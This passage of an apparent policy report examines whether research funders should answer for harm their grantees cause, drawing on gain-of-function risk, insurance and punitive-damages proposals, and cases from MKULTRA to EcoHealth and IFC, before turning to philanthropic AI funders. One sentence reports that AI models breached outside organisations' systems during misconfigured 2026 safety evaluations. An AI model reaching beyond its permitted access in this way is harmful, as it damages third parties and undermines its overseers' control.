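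The number of possible claimants is a good reason not to recognise a duty to everyone on Earth, but a court could still recognise a duty to the laboratory's neighbours, and a legislature could cap total liability. Congress capped liability for nuclear accidents in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Reactor operators must carry insurance and contribute to a shared pool after an accident. A cap leaves some losses from a great disaster unpaid unless the government steps in, but victims would still receive more than they would from EcoHealth today.

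Hindsight is a problem mainly for negligence claims. After a pandemic, jurors may struggle to believe that the risk ever looked small. A legislature could require them to presume that a funder was careful if it had followed a recognised standard, such as the Nuclear Threat Initiative's guidance. Some funders would then do only what the standard required, but many now do less.

Many claims would fail because plaintiffs could not prove what caused the harm, even if the funder had been careless. If plaintiffs could prove the source of only one leak in five, funders would escape liability for the other four. Courts could make proof easier by presuming that a laboratory was the source of a leak if it withholds its records. Applying this presumption to a funder whose grantee refuses to cooperate would be unfair, unless the funder could have collected the records earlier. The difficulty of proof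 also protects innocent funders, so it is a stronger reason not to rely on liability alone than to reject liability entirely.

Finally, a foundation would pay damages and lawyers with money meant for other people, such as the patients its next grants would have helped. American courts once gave charities immunity from negligence suits partly for this reason, but most states have since abolished or restricted that immunity. A charitable hospital now usually must pay for its staff's mistakes, even though it could have treated more patients with the money. It is hard to see why the law should treat a charity that funds research more generously.

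### Harm greater than the funder's assets

Suppose that courts rejected all these objections and made funders strictly liable. The foundation in the running example can't pay more than its $500 million in assets, so even if plaintiffs always won and took everything, its expected payment for the 1-in-10,000 disaster would be

1/10,000 × $500 million = $50,000.

This is 5 per cent of the $1 million expected harm. The foundation's legal incentive would be the same if the leak could do only $500 million of harm, because that is all the foundation has to lose.

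Making the funder liable too would still raise the expected payment about a hundredfold. If only the laboratory were liable and it owned $5 million, the expected payment would be $500. With the foundation's assets included, it would be $50,500, which is still far too little.

The foundation could also reduce its exposure by making its dangerous grants through a separate company that held $3 million. The company's expected payment would be $300. Courts sometimes ignore the legal separation between a company and its owner, but they usually uphold it.

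The foundation's trustees may be more cautious than the figures imply, because a judgment that took all its assets would close the foundation. But the money is not theirs, and it's risky to count on their fear of an event that will almost certainly never happen.

### Paying for the risk in advance

*Beyond risk-benefit analysis* (Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and Snyder-Beattie, 2016) proposes charging for a project's risk before anything goes wrong. At the time, the US government had paused funding for certain gain-of-function experiments. It had also sponsored an independent evaluation that estimated the risks in numbers but described the benefits only in words, which made them hard to compare. The proposal avoids this comparison by pricing only the risk and adding that price to the project's cost. Funders would then decide, as usual, whether the science was worth the money.

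*Pricing externalities to balance public risks and benefits of research* (Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) describes two ways to find the price. One is compulsory insurance. According to a summary from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, the law would impose strict liability for damage caused by this type of research and require grant-holders to buy liability insurance as part of the grant.

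If we ignore the insurer's costs and profit, the premium for the example project would be $1 million, and the total budget would rise from $5 million to $6 million. The researchers' side would be liable, but the funders would pay the premium through their grants. No court would have to decide whether a funder owed a duty of care or controlled the laboratory, so a funder would gain nothing by avoiding involvement in the research. If it spent $50,000 on a review that halved the risk, and the insurer accepted the result, it would save money because the premium would fall by $500,000.

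Compulsory insurance might also protect research that is unpopular but safe. A politician could not raise such a project's costs very much by calling it dangerous, because some insurer should be willing to cover it cheaply.

However, insurers would have to know the risk. If it were 1 in 10 million instead of 1 in 10,000, the premium should be $1,000, but insurers can't tell the two apart from a clean safety record. An unsure insurer would probably charge too much or refuse to cover the project.

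Insurers must also be able to pay. Hartwig, Niehaus and Qiu (2020), in *Insurance for economic losses caused by pandemics*, attribute the lack of private cover for such losses mainly to the large amount of capital insurers would need. They were not writing about laboratories' liability, but an insurer of laboratories would face a similar problem. An insurer that covered 100 projects like the example each year, at $1 million each, would collect $100 million a year and expect one disaster a century. If the disaster came after five years, the insurer would have collected $500 million and would owe $10 billion.

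To be sure it could pay, it would need nearly $10 billion from the start. If investors wanted an extra $500 million a year for putting that much money at risk, each project would have to pay $6 million instead of $1 million, and funders would give up research whose benefits justified its actual risk. Hartwig and colleagues think that spreading the losses over time would need much less capital, but that in practice this probably requires a government, which can borrow after a disaster and raise taxes later.

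Private insurance is therefore better suited to smaller accidents. In 2007 the foot-and-mouth virus escaped from a laboratory site in southern England, probably through leaking drains, and caused considerable economic damage, mostly because other countries restricted trade. An earlier outbreak, in 2001, had cost Britain about £8 billion. An insurer facing a possible loss of that size would have had a reason to inspect the drains.

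The other way to set the price is through a centrally commissioned risk assessment. Experts would estimate the expected harm, and the project would pay that amount as a charge, perhaps into a public compensation fund. This needs no private insurer with billions in reserve, and the project pays whether or not anyone can later prove where a virus came from. But the experts would know no more than insurers about how often careful laboratories have accidents, and they would lose no money if their estimates were wrong. A government that funded most of the research would also be paying much of the charge to itself, though an agency with a fixed budget would still have to give up other projects to pay it.

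Whichever method it chose, the government would have to apply the requirement to experiments regardless of who funded them. A requirement that covered only federal grants would leave out privately funded laboratories, where LASST thinks the law is weakest.

### Larger damages for smaller accidents

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes another solution for AI developers in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He argues that some possible disasters are uninsurable because nobody could pay for them or no court would be left to order payment, so a company has little reason to fear damages for them. But the careless practices that risk such a disaster may also cause smaller accidents, for which the company can pay. Weil would let courts add punitive damages in those smaller cases to reflect the larger disaster the company risked. Courts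 normally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, but Weil would drop that requirement because he wants companies to pay for the risk they create, whether or not they deserve blame.

The same idea can be applied to the virus project. Suppose that, besides the 1-in-10,000 chance of a disaster, there is a 1-in-100 chance of a small leak that makes forty neighbours ill and does $2 million of harm. If the disaster happened, the foundation could pay $500 million and $9.5 billion would go unpaid. The expected unpaid harm is

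1/10,000 × $9.5 billion = $950,000.

The small leak is a hundred times as likely as the disaster. To make up the difference, a court would have to add

$950,000 ÷ 1/100 = $95 million

in punitive damages whenever a small leak occurred. A foundation with $500 million could pay that. Its expected payments would then equal the expected harm from both kinds of leak, $1.02 million.

The calculation works only if the small leak is evidence of the same danger. If the forty neighbours caught a disease that can't spread from person to person, their illness would be weak evidence of the risk of a pandemic, and the court would have no good reason to add $95 million. The court also needs an estimate of the larger risk. If the probability of the disaster were 1 in 10 million, the right addition would be $95,000.

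American constitutional law may not allow awards this large. The $95 million is 47.5 times the neighbours' actual loss, and in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) the Supreme Court held that few awards of ten or more times the actual damages would be constitutional. But in *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993) it upheld an award more than 500 times the actual loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm. It is unclear how the justices would treat an accident that did little harm but could have been catastrophic.

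Weil was writing about developers, who do the dangerous work themselves. His proposal would apply to a research funder only if the funder was already liable for the small accident, and under *Golden* it normally would not be. But a court could accept a funder's duty most easily in a small accident, because forty neighbours are a limited class of claimants and investigators have a better chance of tracing a local outbreak to its source. A court that recognised a duty to the neighbours could use their case to make the funder pay for the risk of a pandemic, without recognising a duty to everyone a pandemic might harm.

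### Which rules would pay for the review?

The table compares the foundation's expected costs if it skips the $50,000 review with its expected costs if it buys the review and makes the laboratory follow the advice. It assumes that the review halves every risk, that plaintiffs always win where the rule allows, and that the foundation pays the whole premium or charge. Only the last row includes the small leak.

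| Rule | Looks away | Reviews and supervises |
|---|---|---|
| Duty based on control, as in New York | $0 | $50,000 to $75,000 |
| Strict liability for all funders | $50,000 | $75,000 |
| Duty based on what the funder knew or should have known | $50,000 | $50,000 to $75,000 |
| Insurance or a charge at the expected harm | $1 million | $550,000 |
| Strict liability for funders, with Weil's damages | $1.02 million | $560,000 |

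The ranges allow for the chance that a court finds a careful foundation negligent anyway. Strict liability gives the foundation a surprisingly weak incentive to do the review, which costs $50,000 and reduces its expected payment by only $25,000. A duty based on knowledge gives it a slightly stronger incentive, since a careful funder should owe nothing, but still no clear financial reason to do the review. Only the last two rules make the review clearly worth its cost.

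Ordinary liability still makes sense for harm the funder can afford to compensate. If a leak did $60 million of harm, the foundation could pay in full. A sensible reform would be a duty to the laboratory's neighbours, based on what the funder knew or should have known. It would compensate people who now get nothing from the funder, without exposing the funder to 770 million claims. It would do little to prevent a pandemic unless the law also required insurance or imposed a charge for the larger risk. Judges could create the duty, but only legislators could add the insurance requirement or the charge.

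## What has happened to funders after harm came to light?

Some funders have paid money, apologised or changed their rules without losing in court. They seldom did so quickly, and usually acted after a lawsuit, a historian or an investigator had made their role public. Many of the injured people still got nothing.

### Payments to Ewen Cameron's patients

In October 1988 the US government agreed to pay $750,000 to nine of the patients on whom Ewen Cameron had experimented in Montreal. The CIA had given Cameron $60,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988), so the settlement was 12.5 times the grant, before adjusting for thirty years of inflation. The patients had sued for $1 million each, WBUR (2020) reports, but an equal split would have given each of them $83,333 before any lawyers' fees.

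Judge Penn had ruled that January that most of the plaintiffs' claims could go to trial. The two sides tentatively agreed to settle just before the trial was due to start, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Suit on CIA's LSD Tests Settled*. The CIA admitted no wrongdoing.

One of the patients, Val Orlikow, had been asking for more than ten years. In February 1978, her lawyer suggested a payment. In *Letter to Mr. O'Grady from (Deleted) re Your File No. L4730*, the CIA told him that it might have a legal obligation to find and notify people who had unwittingly taken part in MKULTRA drug tests, if their health might still be suffering. The Justice Department held the same view. But Cameron's institute treated hundreds of people, and WBUR points out that nobody knows how many never heard of the CIA's involvement or could not remember what had happened.

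According to The Canadian Encyclopedia, the US government sent the Canadian government a formal apology, which became public in 1984. It also asked Canada not to share details of MKULTRA with former patients who wanted an apology and compensation. An apology on those terms may have helped relations between the two governments, but it did nothing for the patients.

Canada had funded Cameron too, and it took even longer to pay. Canadians learned of the experiments from a television programme in 1980, but their government did not offer compensation until November 1992. According to a Federal Court of Appeal decision, the order that set up the scheme authorised an ex gratia payment (one that accepts no legal duty to pay) of 100,000 Canadian dollars to each "depatterned person", roughly a patient whose habits Cameron had tried to break down. Bindman reported at the time that the justice minister,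 Kim Campbell, announced the money without admitting that the government was legally responsible.

Applicants to the Canadian scheme did not have to prove that the government had been careless, so the scheme could compensate people who would never have sued. A news story reposted by Orwell Today says that 77 former patients received money. If that is right, Canada paid C$7.7 million, several times what the CIA paid.

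The conditions still shut many people out. *Canada Settles with Brainwash Victims*, a 1992 news story, reports that only living patients could claim. An official also had to accept that Cameron's treatment of them counted as depatterning. The story on Orwell Today reports that Canada rejected a woman named Huard three times, although the CIA had already paid her as one of the nine. Lawyers have since sought a class action in Quebec for everyone depatterned at the institute between 1948 and 1964. The Consumer Law Group's *Application for Authorization* also includes their families, whom the 1992 scheme left out.

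### Milbank's apology for the Tuskegee burial payments

For forty years, the US Public Health Service studied untreated syphilis in hundreds of Black men around Tuskegee, Alabama, telling them they had "bad blood". The Milbank Memorial Fund, a New York health foundation, paid their families up to $100 towards each burial if a widow or other relative let doctors perform an autopsy (Fortune, 2022). The autopsies showed what the disease had done to the body, so the payments helped the researchers get evidence they could not easily have got otherwise.

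The fund also had a chance to object. According to a timeline from the Milbank Memorial Fund (2022), the government convened a panel to review the study in 1969, and Clyde Kiser, a member of the fund's staff, took part. The panel recommended that the study continue. The fund kept paying for burials until a newspaper story exposed the study in July 1972.

The men named the fund as a defendant in their lawsuit, but it did not remain one, and according to The Independent it then moved on. President Clinton apologised on behalf of the government in 1997, and a 2009 book by the historian Susan Reverby described the fund's role. The fund said nothing publicly until 11 June 2022, when its president, Christopher Koller, told descendants of the men: "It was wrong. We are ashamed of our role. We are deeply sorry" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2022).

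No court or regulator made the Milbank Memorial Fund apologise. Its staff began to discuss the payments after the police murder of George Floyd in 2020, and an internal review led it to contact the Voices for Our Fathers Legacy Foundation, which the descendants run. The fund says it apologised first in writing and then in person to the foundation's board, where each member explained how they were related to a man in the study. At the request of the foundation's leader, Lillie Tyson Head, it repeated the apology at the annual meeting that November, and she accepted it. The two organisations signed a partnership agreement the following April, before the public ceremony.

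None of the men lived to hear the apology. Their descendants heard it before the press did and had a say in how the fund made it, which is probably the best thing about it. The fund also gave the descendants' foundation money that NPR (2022) says will pay for scholarships, but the amount is undisclosed, so outsiders can't tell whether the gift was generous or a token.

The fund also adopted a statement committing it to racial equity in health. This may affect what it supports, but a funder could hold those values and still fail to ask what its money is for. Requiring someone to read a study's protocol before paying for any part of it would have addressed the fund's mistake in Tuskegee more directly.

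The victims of the Guatemala experiments got a much faster apology. Hillary Clinton, then secretary of state, and Kathleen Sebelius, the health secretary, apologised in October 2010, within months of Reverby publicising her discovery. But that was 62 years after the experiments ended, and American courts have since rejected the victims' claims against US officials and the Rockefeller Foundation. Victims cannot use an official apology as a legal admission to overcome the government's immunity. The same agency ran both studies, and neither apology gave the injured people a right to be paid.

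### EcoHealth loses its federal funding

A government can also stop funding an organisation it no longer trusts. In US law, debarment excludes an organisation from federal contracts and grants for a fixed period. The government does not have to show that the organisation injured anybody, which matters in EcoHealth Alliance's case because nobody has shown that its work in Wuhan caused the pandemic.

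The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) suspended EcoHealth on 15 May 2024 and proposed to debar it. HHS began proceedings against EcoHealth's president, Peter Daszak, within a week. HHS's *Action Referral Memorandum for the Debarment of EcoHealth Alliance, Inc* (2025) records what followed. EcoHealth and Daszak responded in July, and in September they proposed an administrative agreement, which can let an organisation keep its eligibility under supervision. HHS instead sent an amended notice in December. It received their last response on 15 January 2025 and two days later debarred both for five years. EcoHealth had ended Daszak's employment on 6 January.

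HHS (2025) justified its proposal by saying that EcoHealth lacked the "present responsibility" to take part in federal programmes. In the same week, HHS wrote that it was debarring Daszak to protect the government's "business interests", according to the House Oversight Committee's *HHS Formally Debars EcoHealth Alliance, Dr. Peter Daszak* (2025). Both reasons concern whether the government can safely do business with someone. Debarment would not compensate people who caught COVID-19, even if a leak were proved.

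The committee said its subcommittee had uncovered the evidence HHS acted on. The subcommittee did put pressure on HHS, but much of the evidence was older. HHS's *Action Referral Memorandum for Dr. Peter Daszak* (2024) cites letters between the NIH and EcoHealth from 2021 and 2022, as well as the inspector general's audit of January 2023. HHS had moved faster against the Wuhan Institute of Virology, the laboratory at the end of the funding chain, suspending it in July 2023 and issuing its debarment notice that September.

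The grantee and the intermediary both lost their funding. The NIH, which had approved the arrangement, lost nothing because an agency can't debar itself, although the audit's title faults it as well as EcoHealth. One former official, David Morens, has faced a criminal case. He had been a senior adviser at the NIH institute that funded EcoHealth, and he pleaded guilty in August 2026, according to *Scientist Behind Wuhan Bat Research Thanked Fauci Aide* (Bernstein, 2026). He had conspired to hide records from freedom of information requests, and the case also involved illegal gifts. Prosecutors did not charge him with funding dangerous research. Popular Rationalism's *Morens Guilty* gives his sentencing date as 12 November 2026 and notes that the case does not establish where the virus came from.

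### Penalties in the 2025 executive order

Other grantees could face a similar exclusion under the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), an executive order of 5 May. According to Mondaq, the order adds terms to federal life sciences awards under which a recipient that breaks the rules may lose its funding immediately and become ineligible for federal life sciences grants for up to five years. The government may also treat a researcher's violation as the employer's.

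Recipients of federal funding must certify that they do not "operate, participate in, or fund" dangerous gain-of-function research in foreign countries. An intermediary like EcoHealth could therefore lose its federal funding even if it paid for such work with private donations. The rule does not apply to a foundation that takes no federal money.

Institutions must also agree that their compliance is material to the government's decision to pay them. This wording comes from the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses from a recipient that lied to get money. A laboratory that hid a dangerous experiment could owe the government a great deal under the Act, but the Act would not require it to compensate its neighbours.

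The government has carried out only part of the order. According to the Congressional Research Service, the order called for a new policy within 120 days, or by early September 2025. The policy is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. It allows 90 days to create an independent review body, 120 days to issue guidance to institutions, and 180 days, or until mid-January 2027, to write the penalties into awards. When the policy came out, the NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) described the agency as still working with others on how to apply it.

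The restrictions on research took effect much earlier than the new penalties. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) reports that projects the NIH flagged as possible gain-of-function research in June 2025 remain suspended until the agencies finish their guidance. Some researchers have therefore waited more than a year to learn if they may continue, whether or not their work was dangerous.

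Under a new US government policy, researchers whose work may have become dangerous gain-of-function research must stop at once and tell the funding agency within 24 hours. This deadline replaces the vague "immediate" notice that the NIH had required of EcoHealth. The government will also stop funding life sciences research in countries of concern, which would almost certainly rule out another award for work in Wuhan.

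The policy also gives funding agencies new duties. They must check what researchers declare about each proposal and report every year on the projects the review body has examined. The review body may audit up to a quarter of the declarations that a project is not dangerous. But the policy sets no penalty for an agency that neglects these duties. If the NIH again failed to follow up on a missing report for nearly two years, only the grantee would risk losing its funding.

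### A complaints office and the Bridge schools

The International Finance Corporation (IFC), the part of the World Bank that invests in private companies, differs from a research funder because it buys shares and makes loans in the hope of a return. The case here also involves schools, not research. But the IFC agreed to help repair harm at a company it had financed, and it has an independent complaints office, the Compliance Advisor Ombudsman (CAO).

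In 2013 and 2016, IFC invested $13.5 million in the owner of Bridge International Academies, a chain of low-cost private schools. According to CAO's *Second Compliance Monitoring Report* (2026), CAO staff were in Kenya in February 2020 to investigate another complaint when local people told them that Bridge teachers had sexually abused pupils. None of the victims had complained to CAO, but it opened a case on its own initiative.

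CAO's investigation, published in October 2023, found that IFC knew of 23 incidents of child sexual abuse. All but one happened while IFC was supposed to be supervising the investment. IFC had also not properly considered the risk before it invested. According to Devex, CAO also accused IFC's staff of ignoring reports of abuse and later interfering with the inquiry. By the time CAO published its findings, IFC had sold its direct stake in the company and so lost most of its influence over the schools.

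CAO recommended counselling, healthcare, legal help and, where appropriate, financial compensation. In March 2024, IFC's board approved a plan to fund services for survivors in Kenya for three to ten years, but not to compensate them directly. The World Bank's president, Ajay Banga, apologised the same week in an email to staff and admitted that "mistakes were made". A few months later, IFC was also preparing to refuse compensation in another case about Bridge, according to two sources who spoke to The Intercept (2024).

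The survivors' supporters thought the plan was inadequate. Accountability Counsel's *IFC Response to Child Sexual Abuse Investigation Fails Survivors; Evades Responsibility* welcomed support for Kenyan services in general but called it "no substitute for providing tailored redress" to the Bridge pupils. It also said that IFC had never asked the survivors what they wanted.

IFC's own advisory committee later took a similar view. It recommended compensation, and most of its members thought that Bridge survivors should have priority over the general public. IFC refused, arguing that favouring them would be discriminatory, that the programme was a public good, and that it was not a guarantor of the social results of its investments. The last argument does not answer the committee, which had asked IFC only to compensate children whom teachers abused while IFC was failing to supervise, not to guarantee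 the conduct of every company it finances.

The programme has a preliminary budget of $12 million over three years, and two United Nations agencies will run it. IFC expected it to start in May 2026, but it had not started when CAO reported on 28 July. In the meantime, IFC is paying a local organisation to support the four former pupils who complained to CAO in 2023. CAO rated this support "Not Effective".

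Its report explains why. At first, the women got a different counsellor each time they rang the counselling line. When some asked for help to earn a living, the organisation told them to write business plans but gave them little guidance. Three of the four attended a one-day course in financial literacy and received grants of $309 each. The fourth missed both because she had taken a job outside Nairobi with no time off, as her family needed the money.

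IFC has done more to change its own practice. It reviewed about 2,000 investments for risks of abuse, visited the most worrying ones and drew up plans to correct the problems it found. New investment agreements require companies to report sexual abuse, and staff have new procedures for handling those reports. CAO approves of much of this, but IFC has not given it enough information about individual companies to tell whether children are safer. IFC also declined to create an anonymous channel for reporting abuse at the companies it finances, although CAO twice suggested one.

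CAO can't order IFC to pay anyone, and its involvement has not produced a good remedy. But it has kept asking the survivors what they received and has published their answers. Without those answers, IFC's plan would look much more successful than it has been.

### How the four responses compare

The table counts the two governments' payments to Cameron's patients as one kind of response. It measures time from a date by which the funder or the public knew of the problem, though some funders knew earlier.

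| Response | Time taken | Who received something | Change in the funder's practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment to Cameron's patients | CIA: over 10 years from Orlikow's request. Canada: 12 years from the television programme | Nine patients from the CIA; reportedly 77 from Canada | None reported as part of either payment |
| Milbank's apology | Almost 50 years from the newspaper story | Descendants, through a gift of unknown size | A commitment to racial equity |
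| EcoHealth's exclusion | Under 3 years from its late report to its suspension | Nobody | Stricter federal rules, not yet fully in force |
| IFC's programme | 5 years from CAO's discovery to the first support | Four former pupils so far | A review of its investments, new contract terms and procedures |

Exclusion was the fastest consequence, largely because HHS had little to prove. It needed evidence about EcoHealth's reliability as a grantee, whereas a court asked to award compensation would have needed evidence about where the virus came from. HHS could therefore act despite the uncertainty about COVID-19's origin. For the same reason, debarment can't replace compensation, because the government may exclude a grantee that injured nobody.

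The funders that paid individuals directly reported no reforms with the payments, while the US government and IFC changed their rules without compensating anyone. Timing partly explains this. The CIA had stopped funding Cameron in 1960, so by 1988 it had no grant left to supervise. The NIH and IFC were still funding other projects when their failures came to light, so they had to decide how to run those. Funders may also find it easier to admit that their procedures were poor than to accept that they owe a particular person money. IFC admitted its poor procedures quite readily but still refuses to accept that it owes money to the people harmed.

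These cases are not a representative sample, because they include only funders that somebody eventually connected to the harm, often with help from unusually good records. Funders whose part never became public are missing, and there may be many of them.

Delay also reduced the number of people a remedy could reach. Canada's scheme came 28 years after the last treatment covered by the Quebec application, and it excluded every patient who had died by then. Some former Bridge pupils now have children, and at least one can't take time off work to get the help IFC is offering.

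## What accountability after harm could work for philanthropic AI funders?

Philanthropists now fund a lot of AI research, much of it meant to make AI safer. Some of that research could still harm outsiders, who would face the same obstacles in court as the people who sued EcoHealth. If these funders are held accountable for harm any time soon, it will probably be through arrangements they set up themselves, or because a public official acts without waiting for a victim to sue.

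### Who pays for AI safety research

The largest of these funders is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose money comes mainly from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a 2026 digest for people who seek or give grants, estimates that Coefficient Giving gave about $400 million for AI safety in 2025 and will give about $1 billion in 2026. Its 2026 estimates also include $350 million from Longview Philanthropy, which mostly advises other donors, and $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in the AI developer OpenAI. The 2026 figures for all the funders it lists total nearly $1.8 billion, but many are guesses, and some money is counted twice because these funders also give through one another.

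The Survival and Flourishing Fund is much smaller, at around $30 million a year. It is a "virtual fund", which runs a process for deciding where to give other people's money. Most of the money comes from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. His priorities include liability laws for AI, though he may want these to cover developers and not donors.

It can be hard to tell who made a particular grant. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, reports in its list *Funders* that it received $600,000 from Tallinn in January 2025 through a donor-advised fund, which is an account at a charity. The charity legally makes the grant, on the donor's advice. In the same month, Epoch received $200,000 from the investor Leopold Aschenbrenner through Manifund, an online platform for grants. If work that Epoch did with this money injured someone, that person would have to find out whether to complain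 to the donor, the charity or the platform.

Many of the funders also have very few staff. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* counts 70 people working on AI safety at Coefficient Giving, two at the OpenAI Foundation and one at Manifund, which made 234 grants in 2025. On these estimates, each of the two people at the OpenAI Foundation is responsible for $125 million a year. One employee can't check 234 projects closely, let alone investigate an accident at one of them.

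### What a grantee could do to outsiders

Suppose a grantee publishes a training method that makes every developer's models more capable, including in dangerous ways. If this makes a disaster happen sooner, anyone on Earth could be a victim, and nobody could prove that the method was the cause.

A grantee might instead release a program that finds weaknesses in software, and a criminal might use it to rob a hospital. The hospital would know it had been robbed, but the criminal's free choice would come between the grant and the harm.

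Safety testing can also cause harm. In 2026, AI models breached outside organisations' systems during misconfigured evaluations run by companies. Nobody has connected those tests to a philanthropic grantee, but some grantees do similar work. Accountability should be easiest for this kind of harm, because a test usually leaves logs and its victims can be identified. However, the disputes about AI funders have been about speeding up AI development.

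### The $30 million grant to OpenAI

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy announced a $30 million grant to OpenAI, paid equally over three years. OpenAI was then a nonprofit that worked mostly on advancing the state of the art in AI. *OpenAI General Support* (2017) explains that the case for the grant depended more on a partnership with OpenAI than on the money. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other director. He planned to visit about once a week and argue for research on alignment, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend.

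Open Philanthropy also disclosed in the announcement that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. Few funders are this candid in public. But these connections were a good reason for someone else to judge later whether the grant had gone well.

The main criticism is that the grant helped to speed up a dangerous race. In *What did AI safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one critic objects that the case for the grant never considered this. The announcement describes the expected benefits at length but doesn't mention this possible harm. A defender replies that if the grant made the race 0.001 per cent faster and OpenAI 5 per cent more focused on alignment, it was an excellent trade. The critic would tentatively refuse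 the trade if the speed-up were 0.1 per cent. Neither could measure these percentages, and another comment puts the speed-up far above 0.001 per cent.

Hoffman's (2017) complaint, in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, was that if $30 million was not much money to OpenAI, it must have wanted something else, most obviously Open Philanthropy's endorsement as a safety project. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined.

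Karnofsky defended the grant on the Dwarkesh Podcast in January 2023. He accepted that faster progress leaves less time to prepare, but thought that OpenAI cared more about the risks than the company that would probably have existed in its place. He also said that Open Philanthropy tries hard to understand the downsides before a big decision and goes ahead if it still expects more good than harm. "Our goal is not to avoid harm at all costs," he said. This is a reasonable rule for deciding whether to make a grant, but it doesn't cover what the funder should do for people the grant harms.

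Moskovitz argued that the grant money was replaceable. He put the probability that OpenAI would have failed to start without it at "effectively 0%", and thought OpenAI would most likely have raised its next round of funding and created its for-profit company before 2019. He hoped the grant had slowed things down.

A critic replied by comparing AI research to drawing balls from an urn at $1 million a draw, with perhaps a 1 per cent chance each time of a breakthrough that attracts investors. At those odds, $30 million buys thirty draws and a 26 per cent chance of at least one breakthrough. But the grant raised the chance by that much only if OpenAI had no other money, and Moskovitz pointed out that its original backers had offered up to $1 billion. The full amount would pay for a thousand draws, which would almost certainly produce a breakthrough, so thirty more would barely change the odds.

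Moskovitz is persuasive about the money, but a verdict on the grant depends mostly on what Karnofsky achieved on the board, because nobody else would have used the seat exactly as he did. Moskovitz wrote that he was unsure what he could legally share, and that it is hard to establish what difference one director makes. Open Philanthropy had planned yearly informal reviews and a deeper one after three years to assess whether the partnership had changed what OpenAI did. A funder that buys influence could agree with the grantee beforehand that it will publish such a review, because otherwise the people best placed to judge the grant may be unable to explain their judgment.

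### Epoch AI and the founding of Mechanize

In April 2025, three of Epoch's staff, Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, left to found Mechanize. The company planned to build simulated workplaces, tests and training data that AI developers could eventually use to automate all work. Dyos (2025) reported the online backlash in *A tech founder is getting skewered online after announcing his startup aims*.

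Part of the anger was about who had paid for the founders' earlier work. Epoch AI's list shows that Coefficient Giving, under its old name, had given Epoch about $13.3 million before April 2025 and gave another $8.5 million that month. Some people on the Effective Altruism Forum felt that money meant to reduce AI risks had supported people who were now trying to speed up AI development.

Others saw no betrayal. Epoch had produced the research its donors paid for, and at least some of the founders had openly doubted that AI was very dangerous. Employees are free to leave. Nobody has shown that Open Philanthropy knowingly funded Mechanize. Epoch now describes itself as "decidedly neutral" on whether AI progress is good, and says that many of its projects may advance the technology. A donor who gives after reading this can't complain of being misled, but the statement doesn't show what Epoch's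 donors understood in 2022.

Coefficient Giving evidently still trusts Epoch, since it gave Epoch about $26 million more in 2026, including $22.7 million in October. This funding is the clearest indication of Coefficient's view of the affair, and it suggests that Coefficient does not hold Epoch responsible for what Epoch's former employees did after leaving.

One participant in the forum discussion asked whether Epoch should return some of its older grants. In early 2023, Epoch was raising money to last until September 2025, and its outlook may have changed before it spent everything. He argued that if a progressive campaign group became moderate, it generally shouldn't spend progressives' donations on its new position. He admitted that any change at Epoch was smaller, and that there was a good case that its donors had got the forecasts and data they wanted. Another participant asked which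 changes would require returning money, since charities often change direction with their main funder's approval.

The case for a refund from Epoch looks weak. It would be much stronger if Epoch itself had become Mechanize and kept the money. Either way, the refund would go to a donor, not to someone who lost her job to a machine or was injured by an AI system that arrived a year earlier because of Mechanize.

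### Do AI laws reach grantmakers?

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, places its main duties on developers. They must report critical safety incidents to the state, and the largest must publish how they manage catastrophic risks. The Act defines a developer as someone who has trained or started to train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A foundation that only pays another organisation to study AI does not meet this definition, and very few of its grantees could afford to train a model that large. New York's RAISE Act also targets developers of the largest models.

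The European Union's AI Act could apply to some funders. Its duties fall mostly on providers and on organisations that use AI systems professionally. A provider includes anyone who has a system or model developed and puts it on the market under their own name, even free of charge. A foundation that commissioned a model and released it under its own name could therefore be a provider. If it instead made an ordinary grant and the laboratory released the model, the laboratory would be the provider.

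Under these laws, as in the New York cases, a funder avoids most duties by having someone else do the work under their own name. An outsider injured by a grantee would have to rely on ordinary negligence law or on whatever the funder had agreed to do.

### When the funder controls a developer

The OpenAI Foundation is in a very different position, because it oversees a company that builds AI. The Foundation says its Safety and Security Committee governs safety and security practices across all of OpenAI, including the for-profit company, OpenAI Group PBC. This description comes from its notice about a new director, Paul Christiano, who once advised Open Philanthropy.

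People outside the company who were injured by one of OpenAI's own systems could point to this committee as the kind of control that EcoHealth's opponents could not show, but they would not automatically win. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), a pollution case, the Supreme Court held that a parent company is not liable just for owning and controlling a subsidiary, but can be liable for its own part in running the polluting plant. By analogy, the Foundation would be most likely to be held liable if its committee had reviewed the risk that caused the injury and made a careless decision about it. The injured people would also have to prove a duty of care and causation.

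It also has more money than most funders, with an initial grantmaking programme of $25 billion, according to a news item reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation. A funder that size could pay for a disaster that would bankrupt the $500 million foundation in the running example. But much of its wealth is its stake in OpenAI. If an OpenAI system caused a $10 billion disaster and the company lost half its value, $25 billion in shares would be worth $12.5 billion just when the victims needed the money. Any reserve for compensation should therefore hold assets other than OpenAI shares.

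When the OpenAI Foundation funds an outside laboratory, it is in the same position as any other funder if that laboratory has an accident. But if the laboratory studies OpenAI's models, an honest report on an accident could hurt the company and, with it, the Foundation, so someone independent of both should choose the investigators.

### An invented grant

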